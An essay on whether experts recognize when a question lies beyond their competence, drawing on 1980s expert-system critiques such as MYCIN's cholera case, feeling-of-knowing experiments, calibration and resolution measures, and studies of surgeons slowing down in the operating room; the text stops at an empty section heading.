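# Whether human experts recognize when they leave their competence

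## The claim that experts know when they are out of their depth

A familiar claim is that good specialists know when a question is beyond what they can judge. Writers on artificial intelligence often add that machines do not, and that they keep answering with the same confidence after their answers have stopped being any good. These claims matter for how far people should trust a doctor, an engineer or a program, since anyone who knows the limits of their skill can stop, check or call a colleague before an error does harm.

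The claim concerns the competence boundary, the point past which a person's or a system's accuracy on a kind of question falls well below its usual level. A radiologist who reads chest scans reliably and knee scans poorly has a boundary somewhere between the two. The boundary exists whether or not the radiologist senses it, but the claim is that experts do sense it at the moment when it matters.

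### Expert systems and the origin of the contrast

The comparison entered artificial intelligence through expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, often "if these findings, then this conclusion". Programmers interviewed a specialist over months or years, wrote down the rules, and corrected them when the program made mistakes. The best-known example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that used a patient's symptoms and laboratory results to recommend antibiotics to physicians treating blood infections and meningitis.

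MYCIN did well within its domain. *Applied Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Lenat, 1981), a set of draft slides for a conference talk, reports a trial in which eight experts judged treatment plans for ten meningitis cases. Out of a possible 80, MYCIN's plans scored 52, those of five faculty members scored between 34 and 50, and a student's scored 24. Yet the slides' summary of the state of the art also lists "limited self-knowledge", explained only as scope and limitations.

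Bruce Buchanan, one of the Stanford builders, wrote in *Research on Expert Systems* (1981) that the programs offered little guidance on whether a new problem suited them or on "the boundaries of their own expertise". He added that Socrates had counted it a mark of wisdom to know "when not to claim expertise". Buchanan's list of shortcomings matches the slides almost line for line, so the two documents are better read as one judgment shared by a small circle of colleagues than as two independent judgments.

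The standard illustration came from a critic, McCarthy (1984), who called expert systems brittle in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and that "they usually don't recognize their own limitations". He wrote that MYCIN, if told that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, will recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

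MYCIN had some safeguards. Buchanan explained that when too many facts about a case were missing, the program told the user it could not draw a reliable conclusion. McCarthy noted that it replied "unrecognized response" when a user typed the name of a bacterium it did not hold. Cholera passed both checks. The program accepted the name and had a drug to match it, but it had no concept of illness or death and could not represent a patient dying while the treatment worked.

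Buchanan and McCarthy offered little evidence that human experts know when they are out of their depth. Buchanan cited Socrates, but in Plato's *Apology* Socrates describes craftsmen who knew their craft and therefore thought themselves wise about much else, which counts against the claim. McCarthy supposed that the physician using the program "will presumably know" that the diarrhoea needs treatment too. That is plausible for cholera, which any physician has studied, but only the program is outside its competence in this case, so the example does not show what physicians do outside theirs.

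*On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, contains the fullest comparison of the period, though it hardly mentions self-knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe expert systems as working on a high plateau of competence until they reach its edge, where they "fall off precipitously". They write that people have the same difficulty, but "their plateau is much broader and their fall is more graceful", and they attribute the difference to breadth of knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, the handbook entries for the components, experience with the same manufacturer's other products, and finally switching the circuit off and on. A program for skin diseases has no such knowledge to fall back on, and might diagnose a rusty car with measles.

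An engineer could do everything in that example without suspecting that the circuit was too hard. The writing of the 1980s therefore contains two easily confused claims. One is that people fail more gradually than programs, and the other is that people notice when they are about to fail. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, which is the popular version.

### Four ways to leave one's competence

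Being "out of one's depth" covers several different situations, and an expert may be alert in one of them and oblivious in another.

The plainest case is a question from another field, as when someone asks a heart surgeon about interest rates. Everyone can see that the subject has changed, and there is usually someone better placed to answer. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, a review of several working programs, pointed out that the medical specialties have separate training and certification, and that doctors have developed a protocol for referring patients when a problem reaches the limits of one expert's knowledge. They gave this as a reason to pool the knowledge of many experts in one program. It is ambiguous evidence that doctors know their limits, because the protocol specifies where to send a patient, but the doctor must still recognize when to refer. That is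 easy when the complaint plainly belongs to another department, and harder when a question from another field resembles one from the expert's own, as when a physicist models an epidemic with equations that look like those of physics.

An unfamiliar case within one's own field gives no such outward sign. A dermatologist may see a rash that looks like a common one but comes from a rare disease. The patient is in the right clinic and the instruments are the usual ones, so any warning must come from details that do not fit. Bobrow and colleagues held that experts handle common cases with specialised knowledge gained through practice, and tend to reason from fundamentals only in difficult and unusual ones. If so, experts have a second method for unusual cases, which MYCIN lacked because it had no model of how the body works. But before an expert can switch methods, someone must recognise that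 the case is unusual, which is the ability in question.

Some professions perform tasks without real skill. Their members may train for a task, do it daily and charge for it, and still do no better than chance or a simple formula. Picking individual shares is the usual example, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein discussed such tasks in their debate over when to trust expert intuition. The problem also mattered to people who built expert systems, because they needed a real skill to copy. Bobrow and colleagues warned that wanting "an expert who can make money on the stock market" does not make a feasible project. They advised builders to look for someone who had solved the problem many times, rather than someone who merely had a theory of how such cases should go. Members of a profession can find it hard to see that they lack skill, because the cases look familiar, colleagues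 work in the same way, and results arrive late or not at all. The task will not feel strange to them, but a count of their past results would show that it is outside their competence.

Finally, some questions cannot be answered by anyone, such as which party will govern a country in forty years' time. These questions may fall squarely within a specialist's subject, so the specialist seems the natural person to ask. Referring them to someone else does not help, because nobody is better placed to answer. By contrast, when experts perform a task without skill, a formula or another profession may well do better. There is no sharp boundary between the two cases, and it can take years of records for experts to find out which kind of question they have been answering.

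A study of any one of these situations provides little evidence about the others. For example, a surgeon may readily decline to discuss interest rates and still misread a rare complication.

### Noticing and acting

The claim also combines two abilities, and an expert can have one without the other. Monitoring is judging how likely one's own answer is to be right. Control is acting on that judgment by answering, checking, hedging, declining or handing the task to someone else. Saying that an expert "knows her limits" credits her with both.

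Experts can recognize the limits of their competence (good monitoring) and still act beyond them (poor control). A junior doctor on a night shift may feel quite sure that a case is beyond her but treat it anyway because no senior colleague answers the phone. A consultant may keep his doubts to himself because a client has paid for an opinion. An observer who sees only the prescription or the report would wrongly conclude that neither had noticed the limit.

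Experts can also hand over the right cases without sensing that they are out of their depth. If a clinic requires every doctor to refer children under a certain age, a doctor can follow the rule without feeling uncertain about any of them. Programs of the 1980s could also defer by rule. Pride, an expert system that helped Xerox engineers design the paper-moving parts of copiers, checked each design against a list of constraints. Bobrow and colleagues describe how, when a design broke a constraint and the stored remedies failed to repair it, the program prompted the human designer for guidance. This kind of deferral works, but it relies on a test written in advance and covers only the failures that the test's writer foresaw.

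Before writing any code, the builders of Pride studied how Xerox's engineers worked. Some engineers produced plausible designs but could not analyse them well enough to tell whether they would meet the requirements. Others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. This was an informal finding at one company, without counts. Still, it shows that a person who can produce an answer may not be able to judge it, even when they are a specialist working on their own subject.

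Whether an expert answers or declines a question is weak evidence of whether they recognize the limits of their competence. An expert may answer despite having doubts, or decline for fear of a lawsuit. Researchers therefore ask people how confident they are in each answer, usually as a percentage, and compare those percentages with how often the answers are correct.

### Three measures of self-knowledge

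Confidence can be compared with accuracy in more than one way, and the choice of measure matters for the claim. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Resolution, a measure from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, is how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. Separation, which comes from the psychologist Frank Yates, is the mean confidence in right answers minus the mean confidence in wrong ones.

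Two hypothetical doctors each diagnose 20 patients and get 12 right. The first states 60% confidence in every diagnosis. The second states 90% confidence in each of the 12 correct diagnoses and 15% in each of the 8 wrong ones.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Confidence when right | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence when wrong | 60% | 15% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 60% |
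| Resolution | 0 | 0.24 |
| Separation | 0 points | 75 points |

To compute resolution, group the answers by stated confidence. For each group, take the share that is right, subtract the overall share that is right, and square the difference. Then average the squares over all the answers. The first doctor has a single group, whose share of 0.6 equals the overall share, so the result is 0. The second has 12 answers in a group where everything is right and 8 in a group where everything is wrong:

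(12 × (1 − 0.6)² + 8 × (0 − 0.6)²) / 20 = (1.92 + 2.88) / 20 = 0.24

Someone who gets 60% of answers right can score at most 0.24, which is the share right (0.6) times the share wrong (0.4).

The first doctor is perfectly calibrated, because he gives every diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and is right 60% of the time. The second is slightly miscalibrated, because her "90%" diagnoses are always right and her "15%" diagnoses are always wrong. But only the second knows which cases to hand over. If she passes on the 8 patients whose diagnoses she doubts, every diagnosis she keeps is correct. If the first doctor passes on 8 patients, he has to choose them at random and can expect about 7 of the remaining 12 diagnoses to be right. A person can thus judge their general level of skill accurately without being able to tell which cases are beyond it.

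Resolution and separation usually lead to the same conclusion, but they can differ. A doctor who said "61%" when right and "59%" when wrong would have the full resolution of 0.24 but a separation of only 2 points. Her confidence would distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones, but a colleague listening to her would hardly notice the difference. Resolution also does not measure direction, so a doctor who was confident exactly when wrong would score 0.24 as well, with a separation of minus 75 points. Small samples can also inflate resolution. If every answer has a different confidence figure, each group holds one answer and the score automatically reaches its maximum. Researchers therefore sort confidence into a few broad bands before they compute it.

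The three measures can test the claim only if the questions come from both inside and outside the expert's area of competence. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time in her own field and 50% of the time in a neighbouring one, but says "90%" throughout. A researcher who tested her only in her own field would find perfect calibration, while one who asked equal numbers of questions from both fields would find a resolution of 0. Now suppose a colleague with the same accuracy says "95%" in her own field and "60%" in the other. The colleague is overconfident in both fields, as researchers have often found experts to be, and her resolution is only 0.04 out of a possible 0.21. But her confidence drops where her accuracy does, so by the terms of the claim she knows when she is out of her depth and the first specialist does not.

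## How the mind registers that it does not know

A doctor who says she is 60% sure of a diagnosis bases that figure partly on the diagnosis itself, but people often sense whether they know something before any answer comes to mind. They may be certain they know an actor's name even when they cannot recall it, yet can say at once that they have no idea of the actor's telephone number. Psychologists call this sense the feeling of knowing. It can give experts their earliest warning that a question is beyond them, depending on what the mind bases the feeling on.

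### Hart's experiments

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reported the first experiments on the subject, one with 22 people and one with 16. Hart asked general-knowledge questions, and when people could not recall an answer, he asked whether they thought they would recognize it. He then gave them a multiple-choice test. One question about the solar system offered Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as choices (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). People predicted fairly well which answers they would recognize and which they would miss.

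Hart believed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory even when they cannot retrieve it. Such a monitor would save them the effort of searching for something that was never there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files so that nobody has to open them to see what is there. This kind of monitor would protect experts well, because the directory would have no entry for an answer they had never learned, however familiar the question sounded.

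Koriat rejected the idea of a monitor and criticized the usual experimental procedure. An experimenter might ask for the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. If the person answers "Andorra", the experimenter goes on to the next question. If the person answers "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks whether they would recognize the right answer, which reveals that theirs was wrong. Experimenters therefore learn little from this procedure about people who believe their wrong answers, and these people matter most for the claim about experts.

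### Familiarity with the question

A person can judge a question before finding its answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, argued that a quick feeling of knowing comes from having met the terms of the question before and does not require access to the answer. Their experiments used arithmetic problems made of two-digit numbers, some repeated so many times that people gradually learned the answers. Each time, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and computing it. Reder and Ritter set this deadline too short for anyone to find the answer, so that the choice would show what people felt they knew beforehand. Those who chose retrieval then had 1.4 seconds to start answering and those who chose computation had 20 seconds, but correct retrievals earned much more.

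People mostly chose well. But Reder and Ritter also switched the operator in some problems, so that someone who had been adding 27 and 34 might then have to multiply them. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) reports that people chose retrieval as often for the switched problems as for the originals, although they did not know the new answers.

Schunn and colleagues made some problems familiar without letting people learn the answers, to rule out the possibility that people had glimpsed the old answer and mistaken it for the new one. Five of every seven times such a problem appeared, the screen went blank as soon as the person chose whether to retrieve the answer or compute it. The 20 people whose data they analysed knew the answers to only about 10% of these problems, against 26% of the ordinary ones. Yet when the two kinds had been on view for the same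 total time, people chose retrieval equally often for both. Some of these choices may have been careless, because people received two points on the blanked trials whichever option they chose. Even so, the choices tracked how long people had seen the question rather than whether they knew the answer. In a second experiment, the effect appeared even when people had become familiar with the problems 24 hours earlier.

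Schunn and colleagues explained the result with a model of memory as a network, in which numbers, operators, whole problems and answers are linked points. Each point has a resting strength that depends on past exposure:

B = c × (t₁^−d + t₂^−d + t₃^−d + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each exposure, and c and d are constants. Each exposure adds an amount that fades quickly at first and then slowly. Reading a problem also gives its numbers a brief burst of activation, which spreads to any stored problem that contains them. In one illustration, the activation of a point with a resting strength of 20 rises to 60, then falls to 28 after one trial and to 20.3 after three. The resting strength remains, and it is in effect a record of how often the person has met the problem.

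In the model, people choose retrieval when the stored problem becomes active enough, and the answer plays no part in the choice. This explains the mistakes with switched operators, because 27 and 34 activate the old addition problem even when the task is to multiply them. It also explains the good choices, because people usually know the answers to problems they have met often. Schunn and colleagues scored the choices with gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and, like resolution, measures how well a judgment sorts successes from failures. Gamma was 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation. A value of 0.82 means that the choices put two problems in the right order about 91% of the time when the problems differed in both choice and outcome.

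The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn pairs of words, then tested them by giving one word as a cue for the other. People who had earlier rated how pleasant the cue was had a stronger feeling of knowing, but their recall was no better. Producing the second word themselves, instead of reading it, improved people's recall without raising their feeling of knowing. A third experiment, with general-knowledge questions, was less clear because prior exposure to the answer also raised the feeling. The first two experiments still show that feeling of knowing and recall can each increase without the other.

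### Fast and slow "don't know" answers

People can say very quickly that they don't know something when they find nothing about it in memory. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey (1981) had people learn facts such as "Bill has a rifle" and then judge other statements as true, false or unknown. People correctly answered "don't know" to "Bill has a pencil" faster than they judged other statements true or false. But explicitly learning that nobody knew whether Bill had a pencil made them slower to give the same answer.

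The same thing happened with general knowledge. People quickly said that they did not know whether the American advice columnist Ann Landers had a law degree, but took longer to say so about a journalism degree. Glucksberg and McCloskey concluded that people begin with a rough search for anything relevant. If they find nothing, "a rapid DK [don't know] response is made", according to a summary quoted in *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026). If they find something, they examine it in detail and say that they do not know only if it yields no answer. A columnist's work has no obvious link to law but is closely related to journalism, so people had facts to check before answering the journalism question.

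Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing that you don't know*, also found that when a story contained nothing about the matter in question, the speed of people's "don't know" answers depended on how familiar the question seemed. Paul Kolers and Sandra Palef (1976) asked people which cities they had visited. People were quickest to say that they had never been to a city in Asia, slower for Europe and slowest for North America.

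Experts recognize their ignorance fastest in subjects far from their own, where they least need the warning. A heart surgeon asked about medieval land law remembers almost nothing about it and can decline at once. The same surgeon asked about a kidney disease remembers lectures, patients and drug names, and must work out whether any of it answers the question. Recognizing the gap takes longer here, and it depends on the surgeon examining those facts carefully enough to see that they are insufficient.

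People can also infer that something is false from having no memory of it. Most people can be sure that they have never shaken hands with a president, because they would remember it. A physician may similarly reason that a common drug does not cause seizures, because she would have heard if it did. This is sensible if she follows the literature on that drug. In a field she does not follow, she probably would not have heard, so she can conclude little about the drug from having no memory of such an effect.

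### Partial information, right or wrong

Koriat proposed that once people begin searching their memory for an answer, their feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind and how easily. In his account, they cannot directly check whether the details that come to mind are correct, so both wrong and right details strengthen the feeling.

To test this, Koriat needed a task that let him count the fragments. He showed 30 students strings of four consonants for one second each. After each string, the students named the colours of printed words for 18 seconds, to keep them from rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they wished, earning a point for each correct letter but nothing for that string if any letter was wrong. Finally, they rated their chances of picking out the string from eight alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 100, and took that test. Koriat asked for this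 rating every time, whether or not the letters were right, which avoided the flaw he had found in earlier experiments.

| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean feeling of knowing | 18 | 21 | 40 | 64 | 88 |
| Strings later recognized | 12% | 53% | 51% | 70% | 90% |

Both the feeling of knowing and the success rate rose with the number of letters that students reported. To isolate the effect of wrong letters, Koriat compared strings with the same number of correct letters. In 19 of 20 such comparisons, the feeling of knowing was stronger when students had reported more wrong letters. Recognition was less successful in 15 of the 19 comparisons that showed any difference in recognition. On two occasions a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the feeling of knowing averaged 90. Both students had recalled the previous string perfectly.

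The feeling was still a useful guide, with an average gamma of 0.55. Koriat's explanation is that most of what people remember is right. In this experiment 89% of the reported letters were correct, so someone who just counted the letters they recalled would usually have predicted the result well. Students with better memories also had more accurate feelings of knowing, with a gamma of 0.67 against 0.40 for the rest. They did not need to be better at monitoring their memory, because the fragments they recalled were a better guide.

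People have some indirect access to whether what they recall is correct. When students reported four letters, their mean feeling of knowing was 89 if all four were right and 82 if some were wrong. Koriat attributes this difference to ease of retrieval, because correct letters tend to come to mind faster. In a second experiment, with five-letter strings, he compared reports of the same length. The mean feeling of knowing was 43 after fast reports and 39 after slow ones, a small difference compared with the effect of the number of letters reported.

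Koriat had found something similar with real words instead of artificial letter strings. In 1975 he asked people to match pairs of English opposites with pairs of opposites in unrelated languages, and their confidence seemed to track whether they were right. In 1976 he repeated the task with many items for which people tended to prefer the wrong translation. On those items, people were more confident when they were wrong. Confidence had seemed to track accuracy in the first study because most of its items were ones people tended to get right.

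Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, combined the two accounts. In their model, the familiarity of the question affects the feeling of knowing first, so an unfamiliar question quickly produces a sense of not knowing. People search further only if the question seems familiar enough. The more that then comes to mind, the stronger the feeling of knowing can become, whether or not what comes to mind is right.

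### When an answer feels right

Often the search produces a complete answer, and the person must decide whether to trust it. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues proposed that a first answer comes with a feeling of rightness. According to Ackerman, people tend to give the answer if this feeling is strong and think again if it is weak. For experts, a weak feeling would be a second chance to notice a problem after the question itself has raised no doubt.

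One source of the feeling is ease of processing. People take a slow answer as a sign that the question was hard. Speed is a reasonable guide when quick answers are usually right, but people must also use other cues. Ackerman cites a correlation of −0.42 between response time and people's judgment of their success, and argues that it would be much stronger if they relied on time alone.

Ackerman compares two tasks from her own earlier research to show how the signal can fail. In one, people saw three words and had to find a fourth that makes a phrase with each, as "cheese" does with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". They could also click "I don't know", and did so about 25% of the time. Of the answers they submitted, 55% were right. The other task was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that suggest a wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and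 the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On this test people clicked "I don't know" only 7% of the time, although their success rate was just 35%. They were less accurate than on the word task but gave up less often, because a wrong answer came readily to mind.

Further thought does not reliably correct a bad start. Ackerman had people rate their confidence every 15 seconds as they worked on the word problems. The first rating, given within the first 15 seconds, strongly predicted both their final confidence and how long they would take. *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains*, a 2024 review by Fischer and Fleming, describes experiments in which people received new evidence after making a decision. Highly confident people took in the evidence that supported their decision and disregarded the evidence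 against it. A false feeling of rightness may therefore cause people to skip a check and then to make little use of evidence that could have corrected them.

### Familiar words about an unfamiliar matter

These mechanisms all respond to things that usually accompany knowledge, and none detects a lack of knowledge directly. A question about an unfamiliar matter should therefore produce no sense of not knowing if its words are familiar, because related facts come to mind and an answer may follow quickly.

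Koriat imagined people using a very simple rule: they feel that they know whenever any answer comes to mind, and feel that they do not know when nothing does. To illustrate his argument with hypothetical figures, suppose an expert who follows this rule answers 100 questions in each of three fields.

| | Own field | Other field, familiar terms | Other field, unfamiliar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer comes to mind | 60 | 20 | 5 |
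| Wrong answer comes to mind | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Nothing comes to mind | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Questions that feel known | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Share of these that are right | 86% | 29% | 50% |

The expert gets plenty of warning in the field with unfamiliar terms. In the field with familiar terms, she feels she knows exactly as many answers as in her own, but most of them are wrong. She uses the same rule in all three fields, and it worked well in her own because most of what came to mind there was right. The physicist who models an epidemic and MYCIN with its cholera patient both belong in the middle column.

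The opposite error should occur too. A statistician who reads an economics paper may feel lost among its terms although she knows the method under another name. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 word definitions and asked for the words. The definitions differed in how well they led people to the right word and, separately, in how strong a feeling of knowing they produced. Some definitions could therefore give people a strong feeling of knowing without helping them find the word, while others could help them find it but give them only a weak feeling of knowing.

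Fischer and Fleming describe a case from outside the laboratory that fits the prediction well. Researchers showed political decision-makers graphs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In some graphs, a higher bar stood for a smaller quantity. The decision-makers drew less accurate conclusions from these graphs, and their confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right. Bar charts are familiar, and readers cannot tell from a chart's general look that a higher bar means a smaller quantity.

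The same mechanism could contribute to overclaiming, in which people claim to know things that do not exist. Researchers have looked for a comparable signal in language models that distinguishes known names from unknown ones.

### Ordinary and politicized science

Climate change is another test of the prediction, because most people have heard its vocabulary for years but few have studied the science. Fischer and Fleming describe a survey in which members of the German public judged statements as true or false and said how confident they were. Some statements concerned ordinary science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and others concerned the climate, such as whether human activities are the main cause of the increase in greenhouse gases. People's confidence tracked what they knew and did not know about ordinary science, but it did this much less well for climate change.

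Confidence can stop tracking knowledge in two ways. Suppose people state 80% confidence in their right answers and 60% in their wrong ones. This 20-point gap disappears if confidence in the wrong answers rises to 80%, or if confidence in the right answers falls to 60%. The familiarity account predicts the rise, since it holds that a familiar topic produces unwarranted confidence. According to Fischer and Fleming, the evidence points mainly to the fall, as people doubted correct beliefs about the climate more than they trusted false ones.

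The survey therefore supports the prediction only weakly. It shows that people can misjudge what they know on a subject they hear about constantly, but familiarity with the words does not explain why they would doubt correct answers. Fischer and Fleming suspect that misinformation is the cause. Someone who has heard both that humans are warming the planet and that scientists disagree about it may recall both claims and trust neither. Koriat's account is compatible with this, because he held that people sometimes weigh the content of what they recall, particularly late in a search. The survey also measured confidence after people had answered, so it provides little evidence about the quick feeling that comes before an answer.

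Specialists who doubt a correct answer may waste time checking it or refer a patient unnecessarily, but those who feel sure of a wrong answer have no reason to check it or refer the patient. The popular claim is that good specialists don't make this second mistake.

### One general ability or many

There is some evidence that judging one's own knowledge is partly a general skill, which an expert could carry from her own field into others. Fischer and Fleming report a study in which climate sceptics were worse than others at judging their own accuracy on an unrelated perceptual task. The sceptics were also less likely to revise their beliefs about the climate when they saw evidence against those beliefs. Yet in the German survey, people who judged their own knowledge of ordinary science well judged their knowledge of climate change poorly, which a purely general skill would not explain. Fischer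 and Fleming add that effects in this research tend to be small.

More recent work mostly examines when people give up on a problem. Law and colleagues (2025), whose study Ackerman discusses, gave people three problem-solving tasks with the option of not answering. Some people used the option more effectively than others, which the researchers treated as a stable personal trait. Ackerman's own three experiments, with 596 people in total, used both problem-solving and general-knowledge questions. How often people gave up varied with the task and the person, but the confidence level at which they gave up stayed much the same across tasks, rewards and the wording of the option.

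This is better evidence for a general habit of control than for a general skill in monitoring. A person might always give up when their confidence falls below 30%, but this habit helps only if their confidence is low on the questions they would get wrong. On problems like the bat and ball, it often isn't low. Puzzles and general-knowledge questions are also unlike a move between professions, in which someone leaves a field they have practised for decades.

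Koriat's account also suggests that the ability to judge one's own knowledge may not be strictly general or strictly specific to a subject. He wrote that the accuracy of the feeling of knowing reflects people's memory more than their ability to monitor it. A cardiologist could use the same cues to judge her answers about heart disease and investments, but judge the first well and the second badly because much more of what comes to her mind about hearts is true.

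## How practitioners notice that a case does not fit

Anomaly recognition is noticing that a situation does not fit any familiar pattern. A surgeon may find an artery where none should be, or a fire officer may see a fire grow when it should be dying down. Unlike people answering a quiz question, who rely only on memory, these practitioners can also compare what they expected with the case in front of them. Experts depend on anomaly recognition most when a strange case turns up in their own field, where they have few other warning signs.

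### Patterns and expectations

In the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions when they have no time to compare options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, rather than the two the researchers had expected, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). A commander recognizes the type of fire from patterns learned over more than ten years of real and imagined fires, and the type suggests a course of action. He mentally rehearses that action to see whether it would work in this case. If he sees a flaw he changes the plan, and he turns to another only if he cannot easily fix the first.

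A firefighter also uses these patterns to predict what should happen next, such as how the flames are likely to spread. He might take a fire for an ordinary kitchen fire, then see flames behind a wall on the far side of the house. He can tell from those flames that his first reading was wrong, without examining his own confidence.

*The medical pause* (Lee, Szulewski and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors' thinking should change when they notice that a case does not fit. In their account, doctors do routine tasks automatically, follow rules or checklists for less routine but familiar tasks, and reason from their knowledge of the field when a problem is new. A surgeon who meets atypical anatomy during a routine operation pauses, considers the alternatives, carefully applies one and returns to the faster automatic mode. Lee and colleagues hold that only experienced people can do this,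 because novices do not recognize the cues to switch. The paper is theoretical and contains no new data on this point.

If the warning depends on learned expectations, it should be much weaker outside an expert's field. A heart surgeon has few expectations about bond prices, so few price movements will strike her as odd. A physicist who models an epidemic is in a worse position, because he brings expectations from physics and the early data may happen to agree with them.

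Practitioners can also feel alarm at something familiar. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but interviewers went through particular incidents with them and identified a set of cues. Some cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses were well within their competence, because they were recognizing a danger they had met many times. An alarm suggests that a case may lie beyond a practitioner's competence only when it responds to something that fits no known pattern, and studies of experts at work often do not distinguish between the two kinds of alarm.

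### Slowing down in the operating theatre

The most detailed studies of the switch come from a group around Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon at the University of Toronto. *Slowing down when you should* (2007), a review article, proposed that a critical part of expertise is judging when to switch from working automatically to effortful analysis. In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues looked for this switch in practice. They interviewed 28 surgeons from various specialties for an hour each, and observed five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons for 147 hours across 29 operations.

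Moulton and colleagues found four forms of slowing down. In the most extreme, the surgeon stops the operation, perhaps to look at the scans again or ask a colleague for help. A surgeon may also remove distractions, for instance by telling others in the room to be quiet, or may let the conversation continue but stop taking part in order to concentrate. The mildest form is fine-tuning, in which the surgeon attends to a minor event while continuing to operate. The term "slowing down" is a little misleading, because the surgeon's hands may keep their pace while only their attention changes. The signs can be so slight that colleagues miss them. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010), a summary of the study for hospital staff, one surgeon said that he might sweat a little or look less happy.

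A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), sorts the triggers for slowing down into two kinds, again from interviews with 28 surgeons. Surgeons plan some slowdowns before the operation, because they know a step is always delicate, such as tying off the upper blood vessels of the thyroid gland, or because they have seen something abnormal on the patient's scans. Other slowdowns are responses to surprises, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it.

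The planned moments are weak evidence of whether surgeons sense the limits of their competence. A surgeon who plans to slow down at the thyroid vessels does so because she knows the step well. Surprises are better evidence, since only the case itself can prompt the surgeon to react. But even a stuck tumour may be a complication she has handled many times. The studies establish that surgeons change how they think when something unexpected happens, which is a broader ability than recognizing that a case is too hard for them.

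### When the switch does not happen

Surgeons can fail to slow down because they never notice the cue. Moulton and colleagues call this drifting. The surgeon stays in the automatic mode when the situation requires more attention, and errors or near misses follow. Patient Safety Solutions reports that most of the surgeons disliked the suggestion that they ever worked on autopilot. They said they always monitored the situation to some extent in the background, but accepted that this monitoring sometimes lapsed. Lee and colleagues attribute drifting to boredom and complacency during routine steps, when a surgeon joins in the chat and has no attention left for monitoring.

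A surgeon may also notice the cue and explain it away. This differs from drifting because the surgeon has seen that the case does not fit. In *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases*, Leung and Moulton (2010) asked surgeons why they had failed to slow down. The surgeons mentioned time pressure, distraction and fatigue, which leave less attention available, as well as ego, confidence and the expectations of colleagues. Leung and Moulton suggest that in an unexpected situation an overconfident surgeon may look for information that dismisses the discrepancy when she should be considering other explanations. These findings were preliminary and came from the first phase of a study.

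Drifting is hard to study because it leaves little trace. In a passage quoted in the trade outlet HealthLeaders, Moulton and her co-authors write, "Often the only evidence of drifting in these situations is when errors occur." If a surgeon misses an odd vessel and happens not to cut it, neither she nor an observer may learn that she missed it. Interviews are therefore likely to yield far more memories of noticing than of failing to notice.

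The choice of surgeons adds to the bias. Moulton's group picked surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgment, which makes sense for describing how good judgment works but not for estimating how common it is. They had no comparison group of ordinary surgeons. They also did not set out to count how often surgeons slowed down when they should have, which would require an independent list of the moments that called for it. Without such a count, nobody can compute a measure like resolution.

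A later thesis from Moulton's group, *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments* (St-Martin, 2014), came closer to a test because every surgeon saw the same material. St-Martin showed ten surgeons edited videos of six keyhole gallbladder removals, an operation each of them had done more than 250 times. The surgeons thought aloud as they watched, and St-Martin compared the moments at which they voiced concern. The surgeons agreed strongly on some moments, but St-Martin reports "considerable variation" overall and raises the possibility that no gold standard of surgical judgment exists.

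That result may mean that some surgeons missed dangers the others saw, or that some worried about things that were harmless. Surgeons with different techniques may also find different moments risky, in which case all of them could be right about their own operations. Watching a video is easier than operating in some ways and harder in others, since the viewer cannot feel the tissue. Whichever explanation is correct, experts do not all become alarmed at the same anomaly, so a patient cannot assume that a surgeon with an excellent record will stop where another excellent surgeon would.

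### Odd cases and false hunches

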